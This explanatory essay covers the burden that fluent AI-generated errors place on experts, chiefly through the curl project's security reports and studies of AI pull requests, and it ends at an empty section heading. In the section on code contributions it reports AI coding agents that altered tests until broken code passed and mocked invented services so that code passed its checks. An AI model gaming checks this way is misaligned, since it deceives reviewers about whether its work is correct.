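# The cost to experts of refuting fluent errors made by AI

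## Why an error can cost more to refute than to make

AI systems such as ChatGPT can produce an essay, a bug report or a mathematical argument in seconds and at almost no cost. Some of this output is wrong, and finding and explaining the errors takes time from someone who knows the subject, which few people do. The *refutation burden* is the time experts spend on false or worthless submissions before rejecting or correcting them. It affects journal reviewers, judges, encyclopedia editors and programmers. For example, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for moving data over the internet, have had to read through AI-written security reports.

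One small example is a Wikipedia article about Amberlihisar, a Turkish fortress that never existed. According to the article, Mehmed the Conqueror built it in the city of Trabzon in 1466, and a Russian army besieged it for six months in 1877 and 1878. TechSpot reported that the text ran to about 2,000 words and included enough true facts to make it credible. Volunteer editors from WikiProject AI Cleanup, the subject of 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, caught and deleted the article. Wikipedia keeps a copy in its list of known hoaxes.

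Suppose a historian of the Ottoman Empire has to refute the article. Mehmed was a real sultan who took Trabzon in 1461, so the date looks right. The article has 22 references in English, Turkish and Russian, all with page numbers. The historian must check whether each book or journal exists and, if it does, find a copy and read the cited page. If page 167 of a real book doesn't mention the fortress, page 180 might. If the fortress seems to be missing from the standard surveys, it may be listed under another spelling. The historian then has to explain the finding to editors who read no Turkish. Any one of these steps could take longer than it takes a chatbot to write the whole article.

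*Fluency* is how smoothly a text reads, whether or not it is true. A *confident error* is a false statement with no sign of doubt in it. A *hallucination* is something an AI system has made up, such as a fortress or a book, and presented as fact.

### Brandolini's law

Long before AI, people complained that errors were harder to refute than to make. In 1845 the French economist Frédéric Bastiat wrote that his opponents could state a half-truth in a few words, while he needed long, dry dissertations to show that it was incomplete. In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini put the difference at a factor of ten, writing on Twitter that "the amount of energy needed to refute bullshit is an order of magnitude ..." He had been reading the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and then watched a television debate with the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi.

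Brandolini's factor of ten was a figure of speech rather than a measurement, and the ratio varies widely in real cases. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days fact-checking a video about COVID-19 that a pineapple importer had made in about 15 minutes. At eight hours a day, the fact-check took nearly a hundred times as long as making the video. Refuting work can also take less effort than producing it. Brian Wansink, an American researcher on eating habits, spent decades on a body of work that sceptics discredited with much less effort.

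The examples people remember are also a biased sample. Most nonsense convinces nobody, and nobody bothers to refute it. The claims that get a full refutation have already spread, and those take more work to refute.

### Rejecting, verifying and correcting

The ratio varies partly because "refuting" covers three different jobs.

A submission can be rejected without being proved false, because missing evidence is reason enough. It is often quite easy to show that the data offered for a claimed effect are too weak, even when it is very hard to show that the effect does not exist. Wikipedia's editors have sped up rejection with a rule that lets an administrator quickly delete an AI-generated article if it meets certain criteria. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the reason that bogus content is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete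 it just as quickly". ("AI slop" is low-quality AI-generated material submitted with little or no human checking.) Quick rejection risks turning away good submissions. Screening, the quick and fallible look that decides what deserves a full check, also has formal limits.

Verification is a full check of whether a claim, a piece of code or an argument is right. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) lists the steps for a scientific paper. The reader identifies the central claims, finds the evidence for each, recovers the unstated assumptions, and checks that the evidence supports the claims. The reader also has to assess the choice of methods and the limitations, which a paper may acknowledge in one paragraph and ignore in another. A reader can often form a first view of whether a paper is new or important from the abstract and a figure,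 but establishing whether it is right takes all of these steps. Every new reader who wants to be sure has to repeat them.

Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains students and others to edit Wikipedia, describes such a check in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). It ran 3,078 articles from its programmes through an AI detector, which flagged 178, and about half of its staff then spent a month reading those. The staff expected invented sources but found them in only 7% of the flagged articles. In more than two-thirds, the cited source was real and relevant but did not contain the information in the sentence. Most of the edits that the staff later removed had looked acceptable at a glance. The staff who did the checking judged that it takes them far longer to check such an article than to research and write one themselves, though they did not time the comparison.

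Public correction means checking a claim and then showing an audience that it is false. Yates had to check each claim in the video, call experts, transcribe the interviews and then write something people would want to read.

A misread brain scan shows how much more effort it can take to correct an error than to make it. In May 2024, Google researchers published a paper on Med-Gemini, a medical AI model, with an example in which the model reported an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". There is no such part of the brain. The model had combined the names of two different structures, and a neurologist who reads the phrase attentively can reject it immediately. Yet according to Futurism's *Heads, Shoulders, Knees, and Basilar Ganglia*, more than a year passed before anyone caught the error, when a neurologist, Bryan Moore, flagged it. Google then reportedly changed its blog post without acknowledging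 the change and later called the error a typo, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1164* records. Getting it corrected took a close reader, a journalist and the company's cooperation.

### Polish as a costly signal

Readers have never verified everything in full, and for a long time they could reasonably rely on appearances. Careful prose is an example of what economists, after work by Michael Spence in 1973, call a *costly signal*, a feature that indicates quality because it takes effort to produce. Such a signal works best when it takes less effort for people who are good at the job, since they are then the ones who find it worth producing. A long, detailed and well-organised document was hard to write without knowing the subject. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, calls the polished paper a "proof of work" and argues that AI has ended the connection between how well a paper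 reads and how good the research is. That essay offers no data, but others have measured the change.

The cleanest measurement comes from hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used records from Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small coding jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They scored how closely each proposal fitted the job and used click data to measure how long the freelancer had spent on it. Before language models became widely used, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut, on bids between $30 and $250. Tailored proposals came from workers who had put in more effort, and those workers were more likely to finish the job. After language models became widely used, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer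 predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. Among proposals from the site's own AI writing tool, better tailoring was associated with less effort.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers were about as well off as before because wages also fell. The loss fell mostly on good workers, who could no longer show their ability.

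Something similar has happened in science. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. They scored the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether papers posted since 2023 had appeared in a journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. The same pattern appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. The method detects AI use from abstracts alone and misses text that authors have edited heavily, and the results cannot show cause. The AI models are also old by now.

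Readers who took fluent writing as a sign of quality were rewarding good English as well as good science, so losing that signal also removed some prejudice. In the same data, the scientists whose output grew most after they took up AI were those with Asian names, whom Kusumegi and colleagues treat as less likely to be native English speakers.

*Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which reviewers are always moderately impressed by good writing. When polished writing is hard to produce, this weakness does little harm because authors cannot easily exploit it. Once producing it becomes easy enough to cross a threshold, the journal can go from beneficial to harmful, even though its reviewers are no more careless than before.

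The effort of making a case also used to filter out some objections in ordinary arguments. In *AI and Brandolini's Hell Loop*, Phil Calcado writes that for years, when colleagues objected to a technical plan without having studied it, he asked them to show their work, and most dropped the matter. Now they ask a chatbot to make their case, and he receives a long document with the right keywords and many factual errors. If he lists the errors, the colleague can paste the list back into the chatbot and ask for a defence, so his remedy is to stop replying. This is one engineer's experience, but it points to work that Brandolini's ratio leaves out, because a refutation can prompt another round.

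### Whether checking is easier than making

The opposite of Brandolini's law holds for many tasks, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but confirming them takes a fraction of a second. A single counterexample can also refute a general claim. The claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n holds for n from 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40, where the result is 1,681, or 41 × 41.

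AI researcher Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* compares how long tasks take to do with how long the results take to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, a point for which Wei cites Brandolini. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli, but testing whether it is healthy would take years.

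More usefully, Wei observes that preparing in advance can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests can show whether a program works without anyone reading it line by line. Wiki Education now makes its contributors do this preparation. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), when its detector flags a text, the contributor must quote the source passage behind every claim before the text can return to Wikipedia. The checker then compares two passages instead of searching a whole book.

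Some researchers hope to supervise AI systems on the same principle. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), says that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but that if a second AI system points out a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people carry too far the principle that checking is easier than solving. The intuition comes largely from computer science, particularly from a class of problems called NP. Checking is easier than solving for these problems, but only because NP is defined as roughly the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general procedure exists for deciding whether any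 given program will stop.

Critics answered that this hardly matters in practice, because someone who orders a program that stops can reject any program that does not *obviously* stop. The other side argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every mistake, and that an opponent who wants to deceive will hide the flaw where the checker is weakest. The critics reasonably replied that a security hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out.

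Much of the disagreement arises because checkers work in different situations. Checking takes little effort for a person who may reject anything unclear or who has been told where the flaw is. An expert with a fluent false submission often has neither advantage, because nobody has marked the bad sentence and rejecting everything doubtful may mean ignoring a real security hole or a sound paper.

The best-known objection to Brandolini comes from mathematics. Mathematicians receive many supposed proofs of famous problems and dismiss the obviously wrong ones in very little time, certainly less than the authors spent on them. The objection holds when an expert is rejecting a proof, but not when the audience is laypeople, who cannot see what the mathematician sees. It also covers only proofs whose faults are obvious. When a proof is written in a form that a computer can check, the computer does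 most of the search for a faulty step.

### Counting the burden

For the person doing the checking, the ratio between making and refuting matters less than the total. That follows from a simple identity:

total burden = number of submissions × average expert time per submission

The refutation burden is the time an expert spends checking bad submissions. If bad and good submissions take equally long to check, it equals the total checking time multiplied by the error rate. The total includes time spent on good submissions, because the expert does not know in advance which ones are good. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

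| Situation | Submissions | Error rate | Hours each | Total burden (hours) | Refutation burden (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 50% | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| Many more submissions, fewer of them bad | 400 | 25% | 1 | 400 | 100 |
| Same number, harder to check | 100 | 25% | 3 | 300 | 75 |
| Many more submissions, with a quick test | 400 | 25% | 0.1 | 40 | 10 |

In the second row, the error rate has halved but the refutation burden has doubled, because four times as many submissions arrived. If checking time stays constant, halving the error rate reduces the burden only if the number of submissions less than doubles. In the third row, the number of submissions is unchanged, but the remaining errors are harder to spot, so the expert has to spend longer checking every submission.

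As Ma points out for science, a community of experts can keep up only while the total checking time stays within the hours it has. Ma doubts that better AI will be enough to ensure this. People who want publications and don't care about truth can keep using unreliable systems, however good the best ones become. A better generator also lets one person produce many more papers, and even a better checker still has to work through each of them. This second problem depends on how long each check takes. In the last row of the table, an automatic test has cut that time to six minutes, and the experts handle four times as many submissions in less than half the hours they needed at the start.

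## Security reports to the curl project

The data-transfer tool curl is a command-line program and a software library. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain the library, and Daniel Stenberg, who started the project in 1996, estimates that there are about thirty billion installations. He has worked on curl full time since 2019, paid by companies that buy support. Anyone can report a security flaw in curl, and from 2019 to January 2026 the project paid rewards for reports of real flaws. The project publishes reports after closing them, and Stenberg writes about the work almost every week, so outsiders can follow how AI changed the workload of one small group of experts.

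### What assessing a report involves

In September 2025, seven experienced *maintainers*, people who can accept or reject changes to the code, assessed curl's vulnerability reports. Stenberg's slides on curl security (2026) list the same seven. Most of them do not work on curl full time.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl team handles security reports. A report arrives privately through HackerOne, a website where people report flaws to software projects. On average, someone on the team replies within an hour. Several members then try to work out whether the claim is true, question the reporter and run any code that came with the report. This can take a few hours or several days. The team dismisses most reports, or moves them to the public list of ordinary bugs if the fault doesn't affect security.

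A real vulnerability needs more work. The team agrees on a severity (low, medium, high or critical), writes a fix and traces the flaw to the change that introduced it to find out which versions of curl it affects. The team then writes a public advisory and assigns a CVE number, the flaw's identifier in an international catalogue of vulnerabilities. About a week before the fixed version comes out, it warns the makers of open-source operating systems.

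Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that in July 2025 each security report occupied three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours apiece. That comes to between 1.5 and 12 hours of expert time per report. Stenberg could absorb three lost hours in a week, but he pointed out that a colleague might have only three hours for curl that week.

### Invented reports, 2024 to January 2026

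In May 2025 someone sent the project a report of a "novel exploit" in how curl handles HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. The report included demonstration code, a description of the test setup and output from GDB, a debugger that lets a programmer stop a program and inspect its memory. But the function said to contain the flaw did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg later described the report in a talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference in Brussels (Brockmeier, *Open source security in spite of AI*, 2026). His slides for a later talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), examine another example with the same two faults. The crash it described never happened, and the values shown for the processor's registers were made up.

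Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on the HTTP/3 report because it looked legitimate and he had little experience with such reports, although a maintainer can check whether a function exists by searching the code for its name in seconds. Debugger output, like careful prose, used to be evidence of effort, since producing it normally meant running a debugger. A maintainer who can no longer trust the output has to try to reproduce the crash.

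Asking senders for details did not help much, because they usually apologized and sent more text from the chatbot. Many believed they were helping. According to Stenberg, as recorded in Holterhoff's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, a sender in early 2026 could ask ChatGPT for a report of at least 400 lines on a horrible-sounding flaw and give the team a couple of hours of work. Two years earlier, someone who sent a substantial report had usually spent time thinking and testing.

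The *confirmed rate* is the share of vulnerability reports that turn out to be real. At FOSDEM, Stenberg estimated that it had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. By his count, it was about 5% in the first half of 2025.

Obvious AI slop made up about 20% of submissions in that period, and without it the confirmed rate would still have been only about 6%. Stenberg suspected that people had used AI for many of the other bad reports but could not tell for certain, and he called them "human slop".

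The bad reports kept coming until the end of the year. In the week before Stenberg's weekly email of 20 December 2025, the team received twelve reports through HackerOne and confirmed none of them. In the following week's email, Stenberg counted nine reports, one of which was real. The longest was 736 lines, and he thought 20 would have been enough.

Stenberg tried several remedies. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but this doesn't deter someone with a new account. Public shaming had some effect, though not enough. People also suggested a submission fee, refundable for good reports. Stenberg thought this rather hostile for an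 open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting the money.

The project paid rewards of $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg thought this was why senders labelled every report critical. In August 2025, he told curl's mailing list that he was considering leaving HackerOne because of an "intense flood of rubbish". The bounty ended on 1 February 2026, after paying over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. Stenberg had long considered it a success.

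Other people were using AI well at the same time. According to Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, Google's Big Sleep team reported a genuine vulnerability in August 2025, the first that the project knew AI had helped to find. Joshua Rogers, a researcher, then sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, which he had found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyser. The curl team made about 50 fixes from that list, and few of the entries were plainly wrong. Rogers had sorted through the tool's output before sending it, which was some of the screening that other reporters left to the maintainers.

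### Accurate reports in large numbers, from March 2026

After ending the bounty, the project took reports for a month through GitHub, the website that hosts its code. *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that GitHub's system did not let the team publish rejected reports or label the ones that were AI slop. On 1 March the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that by late April slop was no longer a problem and the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%, slightly above its 2024 level. More of the remaining reports also described a real bug, even if it was not a vulnerability. Almost all of the reporters seemed to be using AI.

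The curl project also received far more reports. In his email of 18 April 2026, Stenberg put the average at one every 20 hours. A month later, he wrote in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) that the rate was four to five times that of 2024 and twice that of 2025.

Stenberg was already used to working about 50 hours a week. In May he wrote on his blog that he was spending almost all his days on security reports, and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. He also worried about his colleagues. The team had to clear reports about as fast as they arrived, because a growing list of unexamined security problems was a mental burden in itself. Other work suffered, and in an email of 5 June 2026 Stenberg mentioned an apology to the project's developers for the many proposed changes he had not had time to review.

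The team then stopped taking reports for all of July, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Customers with support contracts could still get help, but everyone else had to wait until 3 August. The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing new features and tidying the documentation. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no attack that had resulted from it, though he said it was too early to be sure.

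By October the load was heavier than before the break. Stenberg wrote in his email of 24 October 2026 that about ten new reports had arrived each day for several days. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he described the main maintainers as "brought to the brink of what we can muster". The project decided to handle low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public from 26 October and keep only high and critical ones private.

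Stenberg acknowledged that working in public does not reduce the effort each report takes, but he hoped more people would share it. Working in public also lets attackers read about a flaw some weeks before users receive the fix. Stenberg called this unfortunate but saw no way to avoid it. The policy leaves out the more serious flaws because of this risk.

The project was also receiving more proposed code changes, and more of them involved AI. Their quality varied, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes their AI agents had written. The project therefore limited each contributor to two open *pull requests* (proposed changes awaiting a decision), whether or not they used AI. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the project also asks people to describe problems briefly in their own words instead of pasting long AI-generated explanations.

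The project kept using AI scanners itself. At the end of October it joined OSS Scanner, a service in which the AI company Anthropic searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. On 5 November an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, one rated medium and the others low. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the maintainers' assessment of them.

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
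|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

In the last case, the scanner's suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 findings pointed to something worth fixing. Few were confirmed as vulnerabilities, partly because the project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Most of the faults were theoretical, and no user was known to have run into them. Thirteen days after the email, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing, and Stenberg was considering leaving the programme if the findings stayed this trivial.

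The same scanner had already found a much more serious flaw, which Luna Tong of Anthropic reported on 15 September. It could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. The team rated the flaw's severity high rather than critical because an attack would work only under unusual conditions. According to Stenberg's blog, an excellent report and a complete working demonstration helped the team confirm the flaw within hours, and the team brought the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg's announcement of that release listed 21 other vulnerabilities it would fix.

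### Why the project cannot ignore the reports

Readers often advised Stenberg to ignore anything that involved AI. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that every report in recent months had involved AI to some extent and that they were typically accurate. A vulnerability is just as dangerous to users if an AI system found it. No law obliges the project to fix flaws, but its reputation depends on doing so, and some maintainers promise secure releases in the support contracts they sell.

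Rejecting every minor vulnerability would not work either. A reporter can appeal to the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue, and if curl refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, someone else will assign one. Stenberg mentioned in an email of 12 February 2026 that a reporter had appealed that month against one of curl's refusals. The maintainers can instead argue that a flaw harms no real user and so is only a bug, and Stenberg intends to do this more often.

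The July break is weak evidence against him. The team ignored everyone but paying customers for a month and apparently nothing bad happened, but the break only postponed the work, and it was safe partly by luck. If Tong had found the September flaw in July, the report would have waited up to a month, while anyone with similar tools could have found the same flaw. Many of the minor flaws are old, though. One that the project published in March had been in the code for almost 25 years, according to Stenberg's email of 13 March 2026, and another month would have made little difference.

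### A worked example

Stenberg has not published a record of hours, so comparing the two periods requires assumptions. The comparison here assumes that each report takes 3.5 people one hour each, which is within his range for 2025, and that the confirmed rate was 15% in 2024 and 2026 and 5% in 2025. It treats "more than one report per day" in May 2026 as 30 a month, and his ratios then give 15 a month for 2025 and about 7 for 2024. In October 2026 Stenberg said higher-quality reports take more time, so the last row doubles the hours per report, though the factor of two is a guess.

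| Period | Reports per month | Confirmed rate | Expert hours per report | Total hours per month | Hours per confirmed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7 | 15% | 3.5 | 25 | 23 |
| 2025 | 15 | 5% | 3.5 | 53 | 70 |
| May 2026 | 30 | 15% | 3.5 | 105 | 23 |
| May 2026, slower assessment | 30 | 15% | 7 | 210 | 47 |

The team spent the most expert time per real vulnerability in 2025, when finding each one took 70 hours of assessment. In 2026 it spent fewer hours per vulnerability, but two to four times as many hours a month in total. These totals exclude the fix and advisory that each confirmed vulnerability then needed. On the same assumptions, the team was confirming four or five vulnerabilities a month in May 2026, compared with fewer than one a month in 2025.

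The time spent refuting false or worthless reports may hardly have changed. In November Stenberg said that about 43% of 2026 reports described an ordinary bug. Another 15% described a vulnerability, so the remaining 42% described no real problem. At 3.5 hours each, those reports took about 44 hours a month. In 2025 the team spent about 50 hours a month on reports it did not confirm, some of which described ordinary bugs. If the time per report stayed the same, nearly all of the extra work in 2026 came from reports that were at least partly right.

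The workload was far heavier during the spell in October. At 3.5 hours each, ten reports a day would take 35 hours, or five hours for each of the seven team members.

### How accurate reports can overload experts

A maintainer who finds that a function named in a report does not exist can close the report. An accurate report about an obscure fault takes longer, because someone has to decide how much the fault matters. AI tools often supply a *reproducer*, a script that triggers the fault. Stenberg says producing one used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work and now takes a prompt or two. Running the script shows that curl misbehaves, but not whether an attacker could gain anything from the fault.

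In May 2026, a scan by Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had described as dangerously good at finding flaws, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. The security team spent several hours on them. According to Stenberg's blog, three were limitations already mentioned in the documentation, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. The model had read the code closely enough, but deciding what counted as a vulnerability took people who knew what the project had promised its users. Similarly, a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code and listed 22 issues. The team had confirmed one as a vulnerability by the time of Stenberg's email of 12 June 2026.

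Duplicate reports add to the work. Several people run similar tools on the same code, find the same flaw and report it separately. Someone must then read each report far enough to recognise it as a duplicate, which takes longer when the reports are long. Many findings also depend on combinations of curl's options that nobody is likely to use. Confirming one of these as a vulnerability protects almost no one, but it creates work for the maintainers and then for everyone who has to install the update.

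In his October slides, Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes of an engineer's time per finding, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The 30 minutes are an assumption by Contrast Security, which sells security products. But even at three minutes per finding, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

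This work also improves curl, which refuting an invented report does not. By May 2026, AI scanners had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl in under a year, including fixes for probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. But the number of people who can find problems has grown much faster than the number who can judge them.

The flood of reports may also end. Earlier kinds of automatic testing found many old bugs when programmers first used them, and then fewer. In March 2026 Stenberg thought the leading AI analysers had already reported most of what they could find in curl, but the number of reports then kept rising, so he was at least too early.

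### Why the reports changed

The reports improved soon after the project ended the bounty and moved reporting to GitHub and back. AI tools were getting better over the same months, so the causes are hard to separate.

The move to GitHub may explain why few reports arrived in February. At the time, Stenberg wondered whether the people sending slop had not yet found the new address. But the move cannot easily explain the lasting improvement, because the slop did not return when the project went back to HackerOne.

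Ending the bounty is a more plausible explanation for the decline in slop. It removed the reason to send guesses in the hope of $10,000, and the slop faded within a couple of months. However, some slop still arrived through GitHub in February, after the bounty had ended. Early that month, Stenberg posted that ending the bounty might not make much difference. An audience member at FOSDEM said their project had seen a 600% increase in such reports despite never offering a bounty. Ending the bounty also does not explain why the number of reports later doubled.

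Better AI tools can explain both the accuracy and the volume of the reports. Good reports from such tools began arriving in August 2025, six months before the bounty ended. Stenberg wrote in an email of 13 December 2025 that people had used AI to find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication, though slop was still coming in. The improvement may have come as much from people choosing specialised tools as from the underlying models. In his interview with Holterhoff in early 2026, Stenberg said that an ordinary chatbot would still make up a flaw if asked for one. The most likely explanation is that better tools caused most of the change and the end of the bounty drove away some careless senders.

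The experience of other projects supports this, since they were not all changing their bounties and platforms at the same time. In April Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether others saw the same trend, and people from at least 27 other projects said yes, including Firefox, Git, Python and the Linux kernel. He called the poll unscientific, and it probably attracted people with complaints. It shows that curl was not alone, but not how common or how large the trend is elsewhere. Stenberg is also on the security teams of a few other projects, where reports had not really slowed by August.

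curl's record is enough to establish that experts' workload can rise after false reports have almost disappeared, because that happened there. It cannot give the size of the effect for other projects. The confirmed rate depends on the maintainers' own judgment of what counts as a vulnerability, and they made that judgment stricter during 2026. curl is also an unusual piece of software. Decades of testing have removed many of its worst flaws, so new findings may be more trivial than they would be in neglected code. And it is famous enough that people want a curl vulnerability on their CVs, with or without a reward.

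## Code contributions to open-source projects

Outsiders send open-source projects finished code as well as bug reports. A contributor copies the project, changes the copy and opens a pull request, which shows the maintainers every added or deleted line and a description of the change's purpose. On most large projects, a server then builds the program and runs the project's tests, which is called *continuous integration*. A maintainer reads the change, asks questions, perhaps requests revisions, and then merges the code or closes the request. A coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs programs on its own, can prepare and open a pull request with little human help, but someone still has to review it.

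### What a reviewer has to establish

Passing tests show only that the code does what the tests check. Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, write that a maintainer must also judge whether the change is correct, useful and maintainable, and whether the project should carry it forward. The contributor may disappear after the merge, leaving the maintainers to repair whatever breaks.

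*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) collects developers' complaints about AI-written code from online forums. Several describe faults that tests can miss. In one complaint, an AI agent wrote code that relied on external services it had invented, then wrote mocks for them. Mocks stand in for real services during tests, so such code can pass even though the services don't exist. Other agents changed the tests until broken code passed. In another case, the AI's code stopped early and skipped most of the checks on what a user was allowed to do.

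Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept various kinds of change without asking for more explanation once the tests had passed. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for each kind.

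| Kind of change, with all tests passing | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Refactoring that should not alter behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The gap is widest for refactoring (reorganising code while keeping its behaviour the same), probably because a reviewer has to trust the author about any behaviour the tests don't cover. For security-sensitive code, hardly anyone would accept a change without an explanation, whoever wrote it. Respondents always saw the question about human-written code first, and the question about AI code put more stress on the need for a human explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship.

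A pull request used to show that its author had made an effort. Robles and German point out that even a weak one could be worth a maintainer's time, because such an author might learn and stay with the project. A mentor quoted in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) could once tell from the mistakes in a newcomer's code what had confused them, but AI now hides those gaps in understanding.

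### How much more arrived in 2025

Afroz and colleagues tried to measure the extra load across 294 popular repositories (a repository is the online store of a project's code). They chose the repositories from a directory of projects that welcome new contributors and collected 1.2 million pull requests from January 2023 to December 2025. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly numbers from 2023 and 2024, used it to forecast 2025 as if nothing had changed, and compared the forecast with what happened.

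The repositories received 6.8% more pull requests than forecast, and the share merged was 1.06% lower than forecast. For one-time contributors, who sent a repository exactly one pull request or issue (a public bug report or feature request), the share merged was 18.18% lower. These percentages are relative. In absolute terms, the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 41%, compared with a forecast of about 50%.

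The increase comes to about 520 extra pull requests a week across the 294 repositories, or 27,000 over the year. The average repository received just under 28 pull requests a week, about 1.8 more than the expected 26.

About 497 of the 520 extra pull requests came from people who contributed more than once, and only about 25 came from one-time contributors. However, the repositories merged about 28 fewer pull requests from one-time contributors each week, a fall of about 13%. Together with the higher volume, this left roughly 53 more of their pull requests unmerged each week than forecast, or one per repository every five or six weeks.

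These estimates are less precise than they look. Repeat contributors sent about 94% of the pull requests, and their merge rate was 3.45% below forecast. If their rate fell by that much and the rate for one-time contributors fell by 18%, the overall rate should have fallen by about 4%, not 1%. Afroz and colleagues forecast each series separately, so the results need not add up, but the mismatch is a good reason not to rely on the exact sizes.

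The study also has no comparison group, because AI tools reached every open-source project at about the same time. Afroz and colleagues also could not see which contributors had used AI. Other changes in 2025 could therefore have contributed to the results. According to GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026*, about 36 million developers joined the site that year, and many were beginners.

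As a check, Afroz and colleagues ran the same model with a false starting date, January 2024, which should have shown no effect. There was none for pull requests, which gives some support to those results. There was an effect for issues, so issue numbers were already changing before 2025 and the forecast for them is unreliable. The number of issues in 2025 was also 8% below the forecast, when it should have been above it if the hypothesis were right.

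The merge rate may have fallen because maintainers became more suspicious, so the fall does not prove that the code got worse. Formal bans on AI code can explain little of the fall. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, traced 92 files on projects' AI rules and found that only eight dated from 2025 and the rest from 2026. Informal suspicion would not show up in these files.

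Afroz and colleagues compare the situation to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a server so many requests that it cannot answer its real users. Fewer than two extra pull requests a week would not overwhelm an average project, but the comparison suits some projects better. Kibana, a data-display tool developed by Elastic, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025. That increase equals about a third of the estimated excess for all 294 repositories, although much of it probably came from Elastic's own staff.

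The comparison also fits the experience of people who mentor newcomers. On a mailing list for mentors, one organisation said it had stopped assigning issues to contributors, and another said it had blocked people for the first time in its ten years. Mentoring programmes attract the inexperienced contributors whose merge rate fell most, so they may have fared worse than most projects. GitHub makes a similar comparison, but about the growth in contributions generally, which it says can feel like an attack "on human attention" even without the AI slop. The repository data for 2025 show a modest rise in volume and a marked fall in the success of one-time contributors, but they do not show that projects in general were overwhelmed.

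### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

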